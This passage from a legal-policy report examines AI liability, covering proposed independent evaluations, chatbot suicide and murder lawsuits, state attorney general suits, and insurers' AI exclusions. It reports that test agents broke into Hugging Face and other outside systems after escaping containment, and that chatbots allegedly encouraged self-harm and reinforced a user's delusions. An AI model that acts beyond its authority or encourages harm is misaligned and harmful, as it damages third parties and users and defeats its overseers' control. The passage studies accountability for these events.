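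By June 2026 Dario Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In an essay that the Assembly committee quotes in its analysis of SB 813, he proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". He compared this to the FAA's regulation of aircraft.

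Anthropic published a more detailed plan alongside the essay. Within six months of the law's passage, developers would have to work regularly with an evaluator who had no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, question its staff, use its most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether the company had understated the danger. Government or pooled funding would help evaluators stay independent. In 2024, Anthropic had thought it unclear what tests would be appropriate and had suggested building a trial version to find out.

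A power to block releases would depend more on good evaluations than any other law or proposal of 2025 and 2026. Officials would need to set a pass mark, and a test that exaggerated a danger would keep a useful model from people who would benefit. The FAA can base its pass marks on a century of crashes and inspections, whereas the evaluators of a frontier model may have a few weeks and a draft from NIST. Amodei's answer in 2023 was that danger might arrive before the science was ready, and the hacking results of 2026 have strengthened that answer.

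Even a good test before release can't cover everything that happens afterwards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this criticism of SB 813's certificates in 2025, writing that no certification process could anticipate every risk of systems used in open-ended environments. A model might pass as a chatbot in March, gain access to a hospital's records in June, and become vulnerable to a new jailbreak in July. The March evaluation would have tested neither change, though each alters what the model can do or who can misuse it.

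Regular reviews and the power to reverse a release partly answer this objection. But like the recalls that Amodei supported in 2023, they work only while the developer controls the model, and they do not compensate anyone. In aviation, separate rules govern compensation. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that FAA approval of an aircraft's design does not generally prevent people from suing over a defect in that design.

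## Lawsuits, incidents and insurance, 2025 and 2026

People were suing AI developers under ordinary law while evaluation standards were still in draft. Families blamed chatbots for deaths, and state officials accused OpenAI of selling an unsafe product and losing control of its agents. Most of the private suits concern harm to chatbot users, and a few concern people whom a user attacked. None of the cases described here involves large-scale misuse or stolen model weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how courts would handle either.

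### *Garcia*: a chatbot as a defective product

Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, had spent ten months talking to fictional characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether anyone had been careless.

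The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. Judge Conway separated the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, so Garcia could use product liability to challenge how the company had built the app, but not the content of its conversations. According to her complaint, the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering. A jury can judge design choices like these without an official test for chatbots.

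Character Technologies also argued that it had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. Conway relied on a 1992 Florida decision about a man whose trenching machine struck a buried electric cable. Under that decision, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must reduce it or make sure others are protected. This rule suits misuse of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it is harder to apply to stolen weights because the developer can't control the thief. A victim would have to argue that the developer controlled the risk before the theft, when it held the only copy.

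Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, citing its own safety policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a system's words. A plaintiff can use a record like that to show what the defendants knew and that the risk was foreseeable, even if nobody had measured how often users came to harm.

The ruling was narrower than some of its supporters suggested. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company. She also did not decide whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, although the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits her with piercing the corporate veil, or holding the founders liable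 for their company's acts.

Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms in January 2026, so the case did not show whether he was right. A settlement can compensate a family, but it gives later courts no ruling on how careful the company should have been.

### *Raine* and the cases against OpenAI

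In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product. In California, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

OpenAI later published a figure that weakens this defence. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate came six months after Adam's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew at the time. But in cases about deaths after the estimate, the company will find it much harder to call such conversations unforeseeable.

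In early 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated the Raines' suit with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion behind that order. Four of the suits base their negligence claims on criminal law. They allege that OpenAI broke California's ban on deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide, and one also alleges manslaughter. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can establish a lack of care, so the legislature has in effect already written the standard. But the suicide statute requires a deliberate act, and a jury may not accept that a company deliberately encouraged a suicide through text its model wrote.

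California's rules on defective design give the families another route. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. The second test resembles the steamboat law of 1838 because the company loses if the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced. Under this test, immature evaluations would hurt OpenAI's case more than the families'.

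The families can take that route only if ChatGPT counts as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes it as a "software based service" and predicts that the question will reach the appeal courts. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

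Plaintiffs in other suits against OpenAI have proposed further substitutes for an official standard:

| Plaintiffs | What they say went wrong | What they compare OpenAI's conduct with |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT discussed suicide with him, and OpenAI alerted nobody in the 23 days before his death | OpenAI's existing technical ability to flag conversations and restrict users |
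| Parents of Wan Bowen, 31 | ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine, and she died | The advice of a competent doctor |
| Widow of a man killed at Florida State University | ChatGPT did not recognise the gunman's plans | A system designed to recognise such a threat |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful | OpenAI's own public claims |

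The medical comparison is the clearest of these because doctors already have a standard of care. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that Wan's neurologist said advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. The claim about newer models could help Wan's parents by showing that a safer design was possible. California does not let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, but its highest court ruled in 1974 that they can use them in strict product liability cases.

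The Habibs' comparison is less precise. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family accuses OpenAI of failing to intervene when it technically could. A company that can flag a conversation must still decide when to call a parent, and false alarms could expose a child's private worries or discourage other children from asking for help. Better tests of the system's error rate would help a jury here. The parents also want to keep children off ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety, so these plaintiffs are asking for evaluation.

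### When the user attacks somebody else

The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University come closer to the misuse that SB 1047 was written to address, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In one of the suits, OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

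OpenAI's first argument depends on how much ChatGPT helped the gunman, known as uplift. If he could have found the same facts in a library within minutes, ChatGPT probably made little difference to what he did. The second argument depends on what he told ChatGPT. The court can investigate both by reading his conversations, without knowing how much ChatGPT helps the average criminal.

Two other cases suggest that harm to a user and harm to his victim need different proof. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both cases to continue in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model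 encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. He did not decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

### Whether judges and states can do the job

Kevin Frazier published his AI Frontiers essay two weeks after the *Garcia* ruling. He called such lawsuits "unquestionably warranted", but doubted that judges and state officials were expert or consistent enough to set clear rules for an industry whose safety practices were still changing. State legislatures were considering most of the country's more than 1,000 AI bills, and he feared small developers could not afford to follow dozens of different laws. He wanted Congress to act, and he also warned of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer.

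The rulings so far don't support his doubts about expertise. Conway did not need to understand how a language model works to see that an app lacked an age check. She drew on earlier cases about a buried cable and a driver allegedly distracted by Lyft's app. But she and Seeborg were deciding only whether cases could continue. Trials will raise harder technical questions, such as whether different training would have stopped the model from encouraging a particular user.

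Frazier's concern is much stronger when officials ask a court to control future development. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under state consumer law and the common law. In September 2026 he asked for an order to stop the company from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. A judge who granted that request would have to decide who could approve the guardrails and what they had to achieve, which would amount to setting up a licensing system through a lawsuit. The lack of evaluation standards is a good reason to refuse.

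Frazier has better evidence on uniformity. In October 2026 eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, and their complaints share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that, counting Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. Those courts could disagree, as judges have about social media. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product liability claims over the design of social media platforms to proceed.

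Congress could pass a short statute settling whether a chatbot is a product, and it would not need better evaluations to do so. California has also reduced the problem by coordinating a dozen of the cases before one court. Most of the defendants in these cases are very large companies rather than small developers. Character Technologies, the smallest, had raised $193 million.

The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the attorneys general did not wait for federal rules on AI. Courts can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its staff knew, without deciding how safe a chatbot must be. But, as with SB 53's safety frameworks, a company can protect itself by promising less. Courts often treat vague praise such as "trustworthy" as opinion, so specific claims about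 age ratings or testing would give the states better evidence.

### Agents that attacked outside computers during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when about 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. The incident closely resembles a hypothetical described by van der Merwe and colleagues, in which a company's test worm escapes before any customer has used the model.

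The lawsuits over the intrusion at Hugging Face have come from parties other than the company itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert staff from their normal work to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

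Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, explains that LASST relies on California's laws against unfair competition and unauthorised computer access. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under the unfair competition law, so Hugging Face would not recover its costs if LASST won. The computer access law lets a computer's owner claim compensation, including the cost of checking for damage, so Hugging Face could have a claim that doesn't depend on any AI safety standard.

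The main obstacle is that the computer access law covers people who act "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew what the agents would do or deliberately avoided finding out. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that OpenAI knew the agents lacked proper safeguards. A negligence claim would not require proof of knowledge, but negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses such as staff time.

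A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, so OpenAI can't simply blame the agents. The law doesn't make developers automatically liable, however. To settle who is liable, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts trace a system's behaviour to the human choices behind it, using the system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care people took.

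A court could ask whether OpenAI had checked that the test environment was cut off from the internet, whether someone was watching the agents and could stop them quickly, and whether the company had strengthened these controls before switching off the models' usual safeguards. Suppose that extra monitoring costs $200,000 per test and that a break-in would cost its victims $20 million. Under the Hand formula, the company owes the monitoring if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 percentage point ($200,000 ÷ $20 million). That might have been debatable before July, but no developer could plausibly call the danger unforeseeable afterwards.

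California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report on the case, he describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents and accuses OpenAI of testing a dangerous product without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem shared by all the main AI laboratories. If every laboratory was taking the same precautions, that is evidence of industry custom, but Learned Hand held in the tugboat case that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

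Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. The affected organisations might have claims like Hugging Face's if they lost money. Anthropic's setup mistake makes negligence easier to argue, because a court would only have to decide whether a careful company would have checked the configuration.

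A third incident involved Australia's Medicare portal, a government website that contained health information. Florida cites it in its request for an injunction as an example of what OpenAI's agents have done. That does not compensate Australian patients. To get compensation, a patient would have to show that somebody had seen or misused private records, and perhaps settle which country's law applied. Limiting which outside sites a test agent can reach would be a reasonable precaution here too, whatever an evaluation showed about the agent's skill.

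Weil's proposal for punitive damages works only if smaller accidents give plenty of warning before a catastrophe. These incidents suggest that such warnings are now frequent for agents that act outside their instructions. That may not be true of biological attacks, where the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself. To avoid discouraging tests of dangerous abilities, a court could penalise poor containment and slow reporting, but not the decision to test.

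### What insurers will and won't cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies. If a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, a policy with CG 40 47 might not pay, even though the shop would still be liable.

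The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits, that rules out claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them then. An executive at the insurer Mosaic told the newspaper that insurers saw AI models' outputs as "too much of a black box".

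His comment supports the claim that AI risk is hard to measure. But an insurer may also refuse a risk it can measure, if many customers could claim at once. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one fault causes them all to claim in full, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault that caused 10,000 losses at once.

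Better evaluations might make such a fault less likely, but thousands of businesses would still rely on the same few models. The exclusions are therefore weaker evidence about measurement than they first appear. They also show that compulsory insurance for frontier developers might need a government or industry layer of cover above what private insurers will sell, as nuclear power did in 1957.

Some cover is available. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only 3 per cent of the cost of the $10 billion disaster in the earlier example. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs worse than promised. It can price that risk because the customer and the insurer agree in advance on what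 to measure, such as how often the system misses a fraudulent payment.

AIUC, a start-up launched in 2025, has written its own standard for AI agents and arranges audits and insurance for companies that meet it. In the 1890s, American fire insurers similarly helped pay for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories and had it test electrical equipment. They had a reason to fund the tests because they paid for fire damage, whereas an insurer that excludes AI from its policies has much less reason to fund tests of AI models.
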